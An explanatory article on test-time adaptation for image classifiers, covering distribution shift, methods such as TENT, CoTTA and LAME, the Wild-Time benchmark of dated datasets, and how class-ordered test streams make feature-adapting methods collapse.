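# Testing adaptation methods on time-ordered data: Wild-Time and temporally correlated test streams

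## What is test-time adaptation, and why does the order of the test data matter?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of techniques that adjust a trained machine-learning model, or its outputs, while the model is in use. These techniques rely only on the new, unlabeled data the model receives. Researchers developed TTA mainly for image classifiers, which lose accuracy when the images they classify differ from their training images.

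Most tests of these techniques present the images in random order, but the order matters a great deal. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) ran TENT, a well-known method, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. TENT's error rate was 18.8% when the images were shuffled and 76.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. The unadapted model had an error rate of 42.3% in both orders.

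That last figure stays the same because an unadapted model processes each image separately, so neighbouring images cannot affect its answer. An adapting model pools information across a batch of images, or carries changes forward from one batch to the next, so its answer for a given image depends on what arrived with or before it. This dependence doesn't have to lead to a high error rate. The method that Gong and colleagues proposed in the same paper, also called NOTE, had an error rate of 21.1% on the grouped images.

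### Distribution shift and the i.i.d. assumption

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Drawing names from a well-mixed hat satisfies this assumption if you return each slip before the next draw. The draws are identically distributed because they all come from the same hat, and independent because knowing one name doesn't help you predict the next. Either condition can fail without the other, and much of what follows depends on which one has failed.

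A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, the data for a shop's recommendation system shifts when fashions change and new products replace old ones. We can distinguish the kinds of shift by writing x for the input, y for its label, and p for the probability of each.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y | x), the rule linking input to label, stays the same. A driving system that learned in clear weather meets fog. The scene looks different, but a car is still a car.
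- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. A diagnostic model that learned from equal numbers of healthy and sick patients goes to work in a region where the disease is common.

Both examples come from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026). The survey also defines concept shift, in which the rule itself changes. For example, the same road surface features can indicate "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet. TTA cannot adapt to pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before and only labels could reveal the change. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) therefore assume that the inputs must change at least somewhat for adaptation to be possible.

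### What an adaptation method may use

A TTA method starts with a trained model and unlabelled test data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sets out a strict version, "fully test-time adaptation", which uses none of the original training data and leaves the original training procedure unchanged. One reason is that a company may release a model but withhold its training data for privacy or profit. Another is that reprocessing that data during use may take too much computation.

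In the usual online form, a batch of perhaps 64 images arrives and the model classifies them. The method then computes a loss L that needs no labels and takes a small step to reduce it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights at step t, xₜ is the current batch and α is the step size. TENT predicts on each batch before updating the weights, so what the model learns from a batch affects its predictions only from the next batch onward.

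Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish online methods from those that start afresh on each batch and those that adapt to the whole test set before making predictions. Arrival order should matter little for methods that use the whole test set, and it affects methods that start afresh only through the make-up of the current batch. Online methods can be affected by the make-up of every batch so far.

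Several neighbouring fields share the aim of coping with changed data, but they work with different materials:

- Retraining, including fine-tuning, needs labels for the new data, and someone has to collect them.
- Domain generalisation does all its work in advance. Engineers train on several kinds of data in the hope of covering future conditions, then freeze the model.
- Domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from the new setting, but needs the labelled training data at the same time.
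- Continual learning teaches a model a series of tasks, normally with labels, repeated passes over the data and often a store of old examples.

Continual learning is easy to confuse with *continual test-time adaptation*, which means running TTA through a series of changing conditions without resetting the model. Maharana and colleagues point out that the two also differ in what the model may forget. In continual learning it may lose an earlier task, while in continual TTA it may lose the general competence it had before deployment.

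Without labels, users also can't measure an adapted model's accuracy while it runs, so they have to judge beforehand, from benchmark results, whether adaptation will help. A benchmark that leaves out some ordinary feature of real data can therefore lead them to choose a method that makes the model less accurate.

### The methods that recur

Many TTA methods act on batch normalisation, a type of network layer that puts each feature on a common scale. For a feature value f, the layer computes

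γ (f − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are a mean and variance, γ and β are a learned scale and offset, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary deployed model uses the μ and σ² it stored during training. The simplest adaptation method replaces them with the mean and variance of the current test batch. Papers label it BN, BN Stats or PredBN.

TENT does the same and also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights, to minimise the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is: H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Wang and colleagues chose to minimise entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct, and because heavier corruption raised entropy. They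 also recognised that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially, by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. To guard against this, they optimised a whole batch through shared weights, though how well this works depends on what is in the batch.

The table lists the methods that appear most often in time-ordered tests. Its descriptions follow *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), which introduced LAME.

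| Method | Family | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-statistics adaptation | Feature-adapting | Normalises with the current batch's mean and variance |
| TENT | Feature-adapting | Does the same, and tunes scale and offset to lower entropy |
| SHOT | Feature-adapting | Freezes the classifier and trains the feature layers towards predictions that are confident individually and varied collectively |
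| CoTTA | Feature-adapting | Trains the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, and randomly restores some original weights |
| EATA | Feature-adapting | Learns only from low-entropy images and penalises movement away from the source model |
| SAR | Feature-adapting | Filters images by entropy and looks for weights where small changes do little harm |
| T3A | Classifier-adapting | Builds a typical feature vector for each class from test images and picks the nearest |
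| LAME | Classifier-adapting | Leaves all weights alone and revises a batch's output probabilities so that similar images get similar labels |

Schirmer and colleagues divide the methods into two families. Feature-adapting methods change the layers that turn an image into a list of features, while classifier-adapting methods change only the last step, from features to class probabilities. Their own method, STAD, is classifier-adapting, like T3A and LAME. They did not test EATA, but Yu and colleagues list it as updating batch-normalisation layers, which makes it feature-adapting. CoTTA fits less neatly because it updates every weight, including the classifier's.

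### The corrupted-image tests

The standard tests of TTA began as tests of models that do not adapt. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that damage ordinary photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
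- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

They applied the resulting 75 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, to make ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes and 10,000 test images each. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images, but TTA models update on them during the test, without seeing the labels.

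Corruption of this kind is close to pure covariate shift. Adding fog to photographs changes the pixels but not the labels or the class proportions. It also disrupts texture and contrast features early in the network, which suits methods that renormalise features.

The gains on shuffled images are large. In 2020 Wang and colleagues reported an error rate of 44.0% for TENT on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, against 49.9% for batch-statistics adaptation. In 2023 Yu and colleagues compared more methods, using only severity 5, the usual choice. On ImageNet-C the source model's *accuracy* was 18.2%, which TENT raised to 43.8% and EATA to 48.3%. T3A and LAME stayed at about 18%, so anyone choosing a method from those figures would have dismissed methods that adapt the classifier.

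Both teams knew that order could affect the results, so both held it constant. Wang and colleagues shuffled the images and gave every method the same shuffled order, and Yu and colleagues also fixed the loading order. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it means that neither study could show how a method behaves when neighbouring images resemble each other.

Some later papers test methods on more than one kind of stream. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resamples the same CIFAR-10 test sets into random and non-stationary streams and averages over ten runs of each. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) reports results on both i.i.d. and temporally correlated streams. According to Maharana and colleagues, however, the most common protocol for continual adaptation still presents the corruptions in a fixed sequence and draws the images within each one independently.

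### Slow drift and local correlation

Time can affect a test in two ways. The first is temporal drift, in which the data change slowly over months or years. A portrait from 2010 looks unlike one from 1970, for example, because clothes, hairstyles and cameras have changed. The second is local correlation, in which each example resembles the ones just before it, even if the overall mix of data stays the same. A camera in a car on a motorway films mostly other cars, then films pedestrians when the car reaches a town.

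Reordering the portraits can separate drift across years from correlation between neighbours. Shuffling them within each year removes the correlation but keeps the drift. Sorting a single year's portraits by class creates strong correlation without adding drift.

Correlation is closely linked to label shift. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images of each of ten classes. If the images are sorted by class, the set is still balanced, but almost every batch of 64 contains a single class. A method that processes one batch at a time therefore faces an extreme label shift that cannot be detected from the overall class counts.

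Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, build this separation into a mathematical model of the test stream. They measure drift by the distance between the data distributions at successive steps. For correlation they use a number ϱ between 0 and 1, which governs how fast the dependence between two points fades as the gap between them grows. Under their assumptions, a correlated batch of B examples guarantees only as precise an update as a smaller independent batch of size

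B / C, where C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

If ϱ is 0.25, then C is 5, and a batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent examples. The formula does not include drift.

A test can have drift, correlation, both or neither. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, classified earlier test designs this way and proposed one with both. The table uses their two dimensions and adds two tests by Schirmer and colleagues. Both tests use yearbook portraits of American high-school students, one with the classes evenly mixed and the other with the images ordered by class.

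| | Neighbours independent | Neighbours correlated |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution fixed during the test** | Neither: one corruption, images shuffled (TENT's original test) | Correlation only: one corruption, images of a class bunched together (the NOTE test) |
| **Distribution changes during the test** | Drift only: portraits from 1970 to 2013, classes mixed | Both: the same portraits ordered by class; or a series of corruptions with classes bunched (Yuan and colleagues) |

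Along the top row, TENT's error rises from 18.8% to 76.4%. Both runs used the same corruptions, so the whole increase comes from correlation, and the result doesn't show how TENT would perform after ten years of change in the data. The bottom row covers very different speeds of change. A series of corruptions can jump from snow to frost between one batch and the next, whereas Schirmer and colleagues limit how far the data may move in a single step.

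## How does Wild-Time measure decay over time, and what did it find?

Researchers need dated data to study slow drift, because corrupting a photograph can imitate fog but not forty years of changing hairstyles. In *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark from five dated collections, training models on the earlier years of each and testing them on the later ones. They were motivated partly by a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but its 2013 estimates were double the real figure.

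### Which data sets qualified

Yao and colleagues chose their data sets by three criteria:

- **Natural shift:** the data come from a real setting, carry timestamps, and suit a test in which a model learns from the past and predicts the future.
- **A performance drop:** a model must score substantially lower on later periods than on held-out examples from the training period.
- **Gradual change:** performance must decline gradually from one period to the next. Existing benchmarks already covered sudden shifts, and a model has a better chance of extrapolating a gradual trend.

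Under the second criterion, the team kept only data sets on which models decay, so they were bound to find decay on all of them. In the appendix to *Wild-Time*, they discuss two data sets that failed the criteria, Precipitation (weather) and Drug-BA (drug discovery). They also placed the dividing year between training and test data where the drop was largest for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimises average error on the training data. We therefore can't infer from the average drop how often models in use decay, or how far a typical model's performance falls.

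Training methods can be compared despite this selection, since they all use the same data. If anything, the selection puts ERM at a disadvantage, because the team looked for the years in which ERM does badly.

### Portraits, satellite images and paper titles

Three of the five collections matter most here.

| | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32 greyscale portrait of an American high-school student | 224×224 colour satellite image | Title of a research preprint |
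| Label | Gender (2 classes) | Land use (62 classes) | Primary subject category (172 classes) |
| Years | 1930–2013 | 2002–2017 | 2007–2022 |
| Examples | 37,189 | 141,696 | 2,057,952 |
| Training years | 1930–1969 | 2002–2012 | The earlier years |
| Test years | 1970–2013 | 2013–2017 | The late 2010s to 2022 |

The other two are MIMIC-IV and HuffPost. MIMIC-IV is a set of hospital records used for two tasks, predicting readmission and predicting death in hospital. In HuffPost, a model assigns news headlines to categories. Wild-Time has six tasks in all.

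The collections change in different ways. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes the drift in Yearbook as mostly a change in p(x), which makes it close to covariate shift. FMoW-Time mixes change over time with differences between places, because its images come from five regions of the world and its training and test images show different locations.

The arXiv task also involves concept shift. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", which once suggested a computer security paper and later became more common in machine learning. The titles alone don't show this change of category, so TTA can't correct for it.

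Image counts for the Wild-Time datasets differ between papers because some counts leave out the images held out for testing. The appendix tables in *Wild-Time* add up to 37,189 Yearbook portraits, but the project page lists 33,431, which is the number left after setting aside about a tenth for testing. The page attributes the drop from an original 37,921 to the removal of portraits from 1905 to 1929. The team removed those years because they held few examples, and the appendix totals imply that they held only 732. The count of 118,886 images for FMoW-Time also leaves out the held-out ones.

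The year that separates training from test data in FMoW-Time varies too. The main text of the Wild-Time paper puts the split after 2015, but the plotted test scores begin in 2013, which matches the appendix. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) trains on data up to 2014 and tests on data from 2015 to 2017, though its Yearbook split matches the original. The code that Yao and colleagues released lets users set the dividing year, so an FMoW-Time score means little unless its author states the years.

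The published Wild-Time paper describes five data sets, but one passage still refers to seven, and the code can still load the rejected drug data. The project page also shows outdated FMoW scores, such as an accuracy of 51.99% for ERM, which the corrected paper gives as 54.07%.

### Two scoring protocols

The main protocol, Eval-Fix, divides the data once. A model trains on everything up to the dividing year, and its makers then freeze it. If Rₜ is its score on test period t, and there are n test periods, the two results are

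Avg = (1/n) Σ Rₜ

Worst = min Rₜ

The average weights every period equally, so a year with few portraits counts as much as a year with many. The worst-period score matters to a user who needs the model to work every year.

Yao and colleagues compare Avg with an in-distribution score computed on held-out examples from the training years. For most tasks, they hold out 10% of each period. They also tune each method's settings only on data from the training years, as a developer without future data would have to.

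The second protocol, Eval-Stream, imitates a team that updates its model regularly. At each time t the model learns from newly labelled data, and the team then tests it on the next K periods. The scores form a matrix in which Rₜ,ⱼ is the score on period j of the model as it stood at time t. With T as the set of training times and |T| as their number, the results are

Avg_stream = (1 / (|T| K)) Σₜ Σⱼ Rₜ,ⱼ

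Worst_stream = (1 / |T|) Σₜ minⱼ Rₜ,ⱼ

where j runs from t + 1 to t + K. Suppose there are five periods, K is 2, and the accuracies are these invented ones:

| Model as of | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 96% | 90% | | |
| Period 2 | | 84% | 72% | |
| Period 3 | | | 75% | 81% |

Avg_stream is the mean of the six entries, 83%. Worst_stream is the mean of the lowest entry in each row (90, 72 and 75), which is 79%. Because it is an average, it can be well above the single worst score, 72%. An Eval-Fix test of the same period-3 model would use only the bottom row, giving an Avg of 78% and a Worst of 75%.

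Eval-Stream measures how long an update stays useful. Unlike the streams that researchers use to test TTA, it provides labels for each period before the model moves to the next, and it doesn't make neighbouring examples resemble each other.

### How far ordinary training falls

Yao and colleagues found that ERM's performance dropped on all six tasks under Eval-Fix. The scores below are accuracies, except for hospital mortality. Few patients die, so a model could reach high accuracy on that task by predicting survival for everyone. The team instead used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived (50% for random guessing).

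| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook (accuracy) | 97.99% | 79.50% | 18.49 | 18.9% |
| FMoW-Time (accuracy) | 58.07% | 54.07% | 4.00 | 6.9% |
| MIMIC readmission (accuracy) | 73.00% | 61.33% | 11.67 | 16.0% |
| MIMIC mortality (AUC) | 90.89% | 72.89% | 18.00 | 19.8% |
| HuffPost (accuracy) | 79.40% | 70.42% | 8.98 | 11.3% |
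| arXiv (accuracy) | 53.78% | 45.94% | 7.84 | 14.6% |

On Yearbook, the error rate rises tenfold, from 2.0% to 20.5%. On FMoW-Time it rises from 41.9% to 45.9%, so most of the mistakes there aren't caused by the passage of time. A method that adapted perfectly to the drift could gain a great deal on the portraits but only a few points on the satellite images.

The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. The 20% figure in the abstract doesn't follow from these results. With the other five tasks unchanged, the relative drop on FMoW-Time would have to be about 39% for the average to reach 20%.

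The 20% figure probably comes from an earlier selection of data sets. In a workshop version, Yao and colleagues used seven data sets and nine methods and reported an average drop of 21%. The abstract on the conference website describes five data sets and a 20% drop, but still lists drug discovery among the applications. It also describes the average as covering "all settings", so the figure may include methods other than ERM. The correct figure for ERM on the six published tasks is 15%.

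Averages over the test years also don't show how accuracy changes from year to year. On FMoW-Time, accuracy falls as the test year moves further from the training data, and on arXiv it is highest in the earliest test years. On Yearbook, however, models do better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, and ERM's accuracy in its worst year is only 63.09%. Yearbook therefore meets the criterion of gradual decline only loosely, plausibly because fashions don't move steadily away from those of the training years, so a later portrait can resemble the training portraits more than an earlier one does.

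Scores might also be lower because the later examples are harder to classify. Yao and colleagues checked for this by training on both early and late data, and *Tracking Adaptation Time* addresses it with new metrics.

### Thirteen ways to train, and no consistent winner

Yao and colleagues then asked whether better training could prevent the drop. They compared 13 methods, counting ERM, from five families:

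- Ordinary training: ERM learns from all the training years together.
- Continual learning: these methods work through the years in order. Fine-tuning simply carries on training with each new year's data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) also penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier years. A-GEM keeps a store of old examples and blocks updates that would harm performance on them.
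- Invariant learning: these methods look for patterns that hold across several groups of data, known as domains. CORAL makes the features of different domains statistically alike, IRM seeks one classifier that is best in every domain, and GroupDRO concentrates on the domain with the highest loss. Yao and colleagues also place LISA and mixup here, which train on blends of pairs of examples.
- Self-supervised learning: SimCLR and SwaV learn image features without using labels, and a classifier then learns from those features. The team ran them only on the two image tasks.
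- Ensemble learning: stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that a model passes through during a single training run.

Invariant learning methods usually need a domain label for each example, such as the hospital a scan came from. A stream of dated examples has no such boundaries, so Wild-Time creates domains from time windows. It slides a window of L periods along the T training periods, one period at a time, and treats each position as a domain, which gives T − L + 1 domains. With Yearbook's 40 training years and a five-year window, there would be 36 domains, starting with 1930–1934 and 1931–1935. The suffix -T in names such as CORAL-T marks the methods that use these windows.

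Comparing windows from 1930 to 1969 can expose a feature that stopped being reliable during those decades, such as a hat style that went out of fashion, but it will miss one that became unreliable in 1975.

The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy under Eval-Fix, with the average over test periods first and the worst period second.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.50 / 63.09 | 54.07 / 46.00 | 45.94 / 44.09 |
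| Fine-tuning | 81.98 / 69.62 | 44.25 / 37.14 | 50.31 / 48.19 |
| EWC | 80.07 / 66.61 | 44.02 / 36.42 | 50.40 / 48.18 |
| SI | 78.70 / 65.18 | 44.25 / 37.14 | 50.21 / 48.07 |
| A-GEM | 81.04 / 67.07 | 44.10 / 36.02 | 50.30 / 48.14 |
| CORAL-T | 77.53 / 59.34 | 49.43 / 41.23 | 42.32 / 40.31 |
| IRM-T | 80.46 / 64.42 | 45.00 / 37.67 | 35.75 / 33.91 |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.06 / 60.96 | 43.87 / 36.60 | 39.06 / 37.18 |
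| LISA | 83.65 / 68.53 | 52.33 / 43.30 | 47.82 / 45.91 |
| mixup | 76.72 / 58.70 | 53.67 / 44.57 | 45.12 / 43.23 |
| SimCLR | 78.59 / 60.15 | 44.76 / 37.00 | not run |
| SwaV | 78.38 / 60.73 | 44.92 / 37.17 | not run |
| SWA | 84.25 / 67.90 | 54.06 / 46.01 | 44.36 / 42.54 |

No method beats ERM on all three tasks. On FMoW-Time, none has a higher average than ERM, and SWA beats it in the worst year by 0.01 points. LISA comes closest to a general improvement. It beats ERM on Yearbook and arXiv but scores almost two points lower on FMoW-Time. Yao and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives is consistently more robust than ERM across all six tasks.

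SWA and LISA do best on Yearbook, scoring about four to five points above ERM. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the team trained each model only three times and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.23 points across those runs.

The gain on arXiv is more reliable. Fine-tuning beats ERM by 4.4 points, with standard deviations below one point for both, and the other continual-learning methods do equally well. The gain is more than half the size of ERM's drop on that task. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the model learning the years in order, which biases it towards the last few, the ones most like the test years. If the meaning of a phrase has changed, the most recent labels are the best guide to it. Invariant methods can have the opposite effect, because they discourage a model from relying on patterns that hold only in recent years. This may be why IRM-T scores ten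 points below ERM on arXiv.

Favoring recent data doesn't always help, though, since fine-tuning trails ERM by almost ten points on FMoW-Time. The paper's discussion misleadingly ranks continual learning below invariant learning on every task except Yearbook, but the scores show continual learning ahead on arXiv and hospital readmission as well.

Eval-Stream mostly led to the same conclusions, but continual learning outperformed invariant learning on FMoW-Time as well as on arXiv and HuffPost. Which family does better on the satellite images therefore depends on whether the model receives regular updates. The comparison favours invariant learning in one respect, because the team did not limit how much old data those methods could store.

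None of the 13 methods is a test-time adaptation method, because they all finish learning before testing or, in Eval-Stream, learn from labels between tests. Yao and colleagues left adaptation from unlabelled data as an open question, so their finding that nothing reliably beats ERM doesn't extend to TENT, CoTTA or LAME.

### Later training methods on the same data

The arXiv result raises the question of how much weight recent data should get. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive an answer for data that drift through many small, random changes. Their method, RIDER, trains on the last K periods and multiplies the loss on the k-th most recent one by a weight βₖ. Under their assumptions, the best weights minimise the sum of two terms:

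- the mismatch between the next period and the weighted mixture of past periods
- a sampling-noise term, proportional to Σ βₖ² when every period has the same number of examples

The first term usually favours recent periods, because they tend to resemble the future most, while the second favours spreading the weight. With ten periods, Σ βₖ² is 1 if all the weight falls on the latest and 0.1 if all ten share it equally. Under the formula, pooling all the data is best when noise dominates. If drift dominates instead, the best weights depend on how the drift behaves over time, and can fall mainly on the latest period or decay exponentially with age.

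Jeong and colleagues tested RIDER on Yearbook, starting from models that the Wild-Time team had released. They kept the features each model had learned and trained a small new network on top with weighted data. Accuracy on the later portraits rose for ten of the 11 methods they tried, although for SwaV the gain was negligible:

| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.93% | 84.03% |
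| A-GEM | 81.03% | 84.89% |
| EWC | 77.54% | 83.13% |
| CORAL | 75.78% | 81.29% |
| SWA | 79.81% | 83.84% |
| SwaV | 77.44% | 77.61% |
| GroupDRO | 76.38% | 76.19% |

In the "before" column, SWA is about a point below ERM for these released models, which supports the suspicion that its lead in 2022 was luck.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. Jeong and colleagues don't report what happens when the same small network trains on equally weighted portraits, so part of the gain may come from retraining the last layers. They also used only one Wild-Time collection, Yearbook, because FMoW-Time needed too much computation, arXiv and HuffPost had no released models, and the hospital models didn't fit the available data. Even the best result, 84.89%, is 13 points below ERM's original in-distribution score.

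RIDER needs access to old training data. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) studied a stricter case in which a developer has only one saved model from each past period and must produce a model for the future. Each saved model started from the previous one's weights and was trained on its own period's data. The tests included Yearbook, satellite images, arXiv categories, news tags, language modelling and news summarisation.

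They tried three simple ways to use the saved weights. Merging averages them, sometimes with more emphasis on recent models. Downscaling multiplies all the latest weights by a number between 0 and 1, in case the model has committed itself too strongly to the present. Extrapolation continues the latest trend:

θ_future = θₜ + α (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

This form applies to models saved one period apart. If a weight rose from 0.8 to 1.0 in the last period, an α of 0.5 raises it to 1.1, and an α of −0.5 lowers it to 0.9.

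None of these methods consistently beat using the latest saved model unchanged. Only downscaling consistently avoided making results worse. For extrapolation, the best α was sometimes negative, meaning that stepping back towards the older model would have worked better than stepping forward.

Madaan and colleagues give two reasons why a model's weights are hard to forecast. First, the future can differ from the past in arbitrary ways unless we assume something about how the data change. Second, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of a network's weights but not its output. A change in the weights from one year to the next may therefore reflect chance differences in training as well as any trend in the data. Starting each model from the previous one's weights reduces this problem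 but doesn't guarantee that the weights change predictably.

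## Does test-time adaptation help on images that have really aged?

Yao and colleagues left open whether a model could keep up with drift by adapting to unlabelled data as it arrives. Schirmer and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running seven existing test-time adaptation methods on three collections of dated images. With the classes evenly mixed, six of the seven raised accuracy on school portraits by two to four points. But on product photographs the feature-adapting methods lowered it by more than ten points, and on satellite images no method beat the unadapted model.

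### The collections and the test procedure

Yearbook and FMoW-Time come from Wild-Time. The third collection, EVIS ("evolving image search"), has 57,600 photographs from Google image search, dated by upload time. They show ten categories of electronic products and vehicles, whose designs changed quickly between 2009 and 2020.

| | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 62 |
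| Training years | 1930–1969 | 2009–2011 | 2002–2012 |
| Test years | 1970–2013 | 2012–2020 | 2013–2017 |
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
| Batch size, classes mixed | All of one year's portraits (limit 2,048) | 100 | 64 |
| Batch size, images in class order | 64 | 100 | 64 |

For Yearbook and FMoW-Time, Schirmer and colleagues used ERM models released by the Wild-Time team. They averaged every score over three training runs of the source model. The methods that update weights took one step per batch and carried their changes forward through the test years, although SAR has a built-in reset.

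TTA methods have settings, such as the step size, that a user without labels has no good way to choose. Schirmer and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method, including 60 combinations for CoTTA, and reported the best result. They searched separately for mixed and class-ordered images. This procedure overstates any gains a user could expect, but it makes the losses stronger evidence against the methods, because none of the settings they tried avoided them.

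### Results with the classes evenly mixed

All figures in this table are accuracies. STAD is Schirmer and colleagues' own method, which tracks how each class's typical feature vector moves over time.

| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.30% | 56.59% | 68.94% |
| Batch-statistics adaptation (BN) | 84.54% | 45.72% | 67.60% |
| TENT | 84.53% | 45.73% | 67.86% |
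| CoTTA | 84.35% | 46.13% | 68.50% |
| SHOT | 85.17% | 45.93% | 68.02% |
| SAR | 84.54% | 45.78% | 67.87% |
| LAME | 81.60% | 56.67% | 68.32% |
| T3A | 83.49% | 57.63% | 66.77% |
| STAD | 85.50% | 56.67% | 68.87% |

SHOT gains the most of the seven existing methods on the Yearbook portraits, at 3.9 points. A version of STAD that needs more computation reached 86.22%. Yao and colleagues had found that ERM drops about 18 points on Yearbook, so even the best of these methods recovers only about a quarter of the loss. STAD's gain over the source model was larger than average in some years of the 1980s, at about ten points.

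The source model's accuracy on Yearbook varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.18 points. This fell to 2.10 after batch-statistics adaptation. Since every method started from the same three models, the drop suggests that adaptation helped the weakest model most.

The feature-adapting methods' gain on Yearbook also depends on adapting to many portraits at once. When Schirmer and colleagues fed in one portrait at a time, BN's accuracy was 73.32%, eight points below the source model's, and TENT's was 61.33%. T3A's stayed at 83.51%. With single images from FMoW-Time, BN's accuracy fell to 3.46%.

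The harm is clearest on EVIS, where all five feature-adapting methods fall to about 46% accuracy. T3A gains one point, while LAME and STAD barely change the source model's accuracy.

The methods had less to recover on FMoW-Time, because ERM had lost only four points there in Wild-Time. That could explain why no method helped, but not why most of them made the model slightly worse. CoTTA came within half a point of the source model but took 200 times as long to process each batch.

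The source model's accuracy on FMoW-Time is puzzlingly high. In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues reported 54.07% for ERM on the same test years, and only 58.07% on held-out images from the training years. The two teams may have selected or processed the images differently. Readers can still compare the methods in the table with one another, but not with the Wild-Time scores.

The five feature-adapting methods also provide less independent evidence than five unrelated methods would. On Yearbook and EVIS, TENT and SAR score within 0.1 points of BN, which only changes the normalisation statistics. Minimising entropy therefore added almost nothing, and the new statistics account for nearly all of the gain on Yearbook's portraits and the loss on EVIS's products. TENT's search included a step size of one ten-millionth, at which TENT would barely change its weights but would still use the new statistics.

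### Results with the images in class order

Schirmer and colleagues then sorted the images by class, with the classes in random order. The source model's accuracy stayed the same, but the feature-adapting methods did far worse:

| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.30% | 56.59% | 68.94% |
| BN | 70.47% | 14.48% | 10.14% |
| TENT | 70.47% | 14.49% | 10.21% |
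| CoTTA | 66.12% | 14.71% | 10.19% |
| SHOT | 70.71% | 14.51% | 10.08% |
| SAR | 70.47% | 14.63% | 10.27% |

Random guessing would give 10% on EVIS, so these methods retain little of what the model had learned. Classifier-adapting methods avoided this collapse.

On FMoW-Time, BN loses 1.3 points when the classes are mixed and another 57 when they are in order, so ageing accounts for very little of the loss. On EVIS, it loses 11 points with mixed classes and another 31 with ordered ones. Correlation in the stream therefore causes most of the loss on both collections, but adaptation can still do harm when the images are shuffled, as it does on EVIS.

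On Yearbook, Schirmer and colleagues also reduced the batch size to 64, so some of the fall from 84.54% to 70.47% may come from the smaller batches rather than the order of the images. They kept the batch size the same on the other two collections.

### Why corruption is easier to undo than ageing

The same methods did very well on CIFAR-10-C, where the images also changed gradually because Schirmer and colleagues raised the severity of each corruption step by step, from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 73.46% for the source model and 88.23% for CoTTA. At the highest severity, CoTTA cut the error rate from 43.5% to 14.7%. Tuning can't explain why TENT and CoTTA did so much better here, because the team took the settings for both from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones.

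Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to where the change occurs. Noise and blur damage the input, which mainly affects a network's early layers. Ageing can change the objects the model has to recognise, as when farmland becomes a suburb.

New normalisation statistics can undo the first kind of change. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photographs, and fog turns every value f into 0.5f + 3. The mean becomes 8 and the standard deviation 1. A value of 12 on a clear photograph becomes 9 in fog, but both are one standard deviation above their mean. Normalising each value with the mean and standard deviation for its own condition gives 1 in both cases, so the later layers can work as before.

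Suppose a feature responds to the keypads on mobile phones, but new phones have touchscreens. The feature no longer separates phones from other products, and rescaling can't bring that information back. Rescaling could even do harm, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation magnifies whatever irrelevant variation remains.

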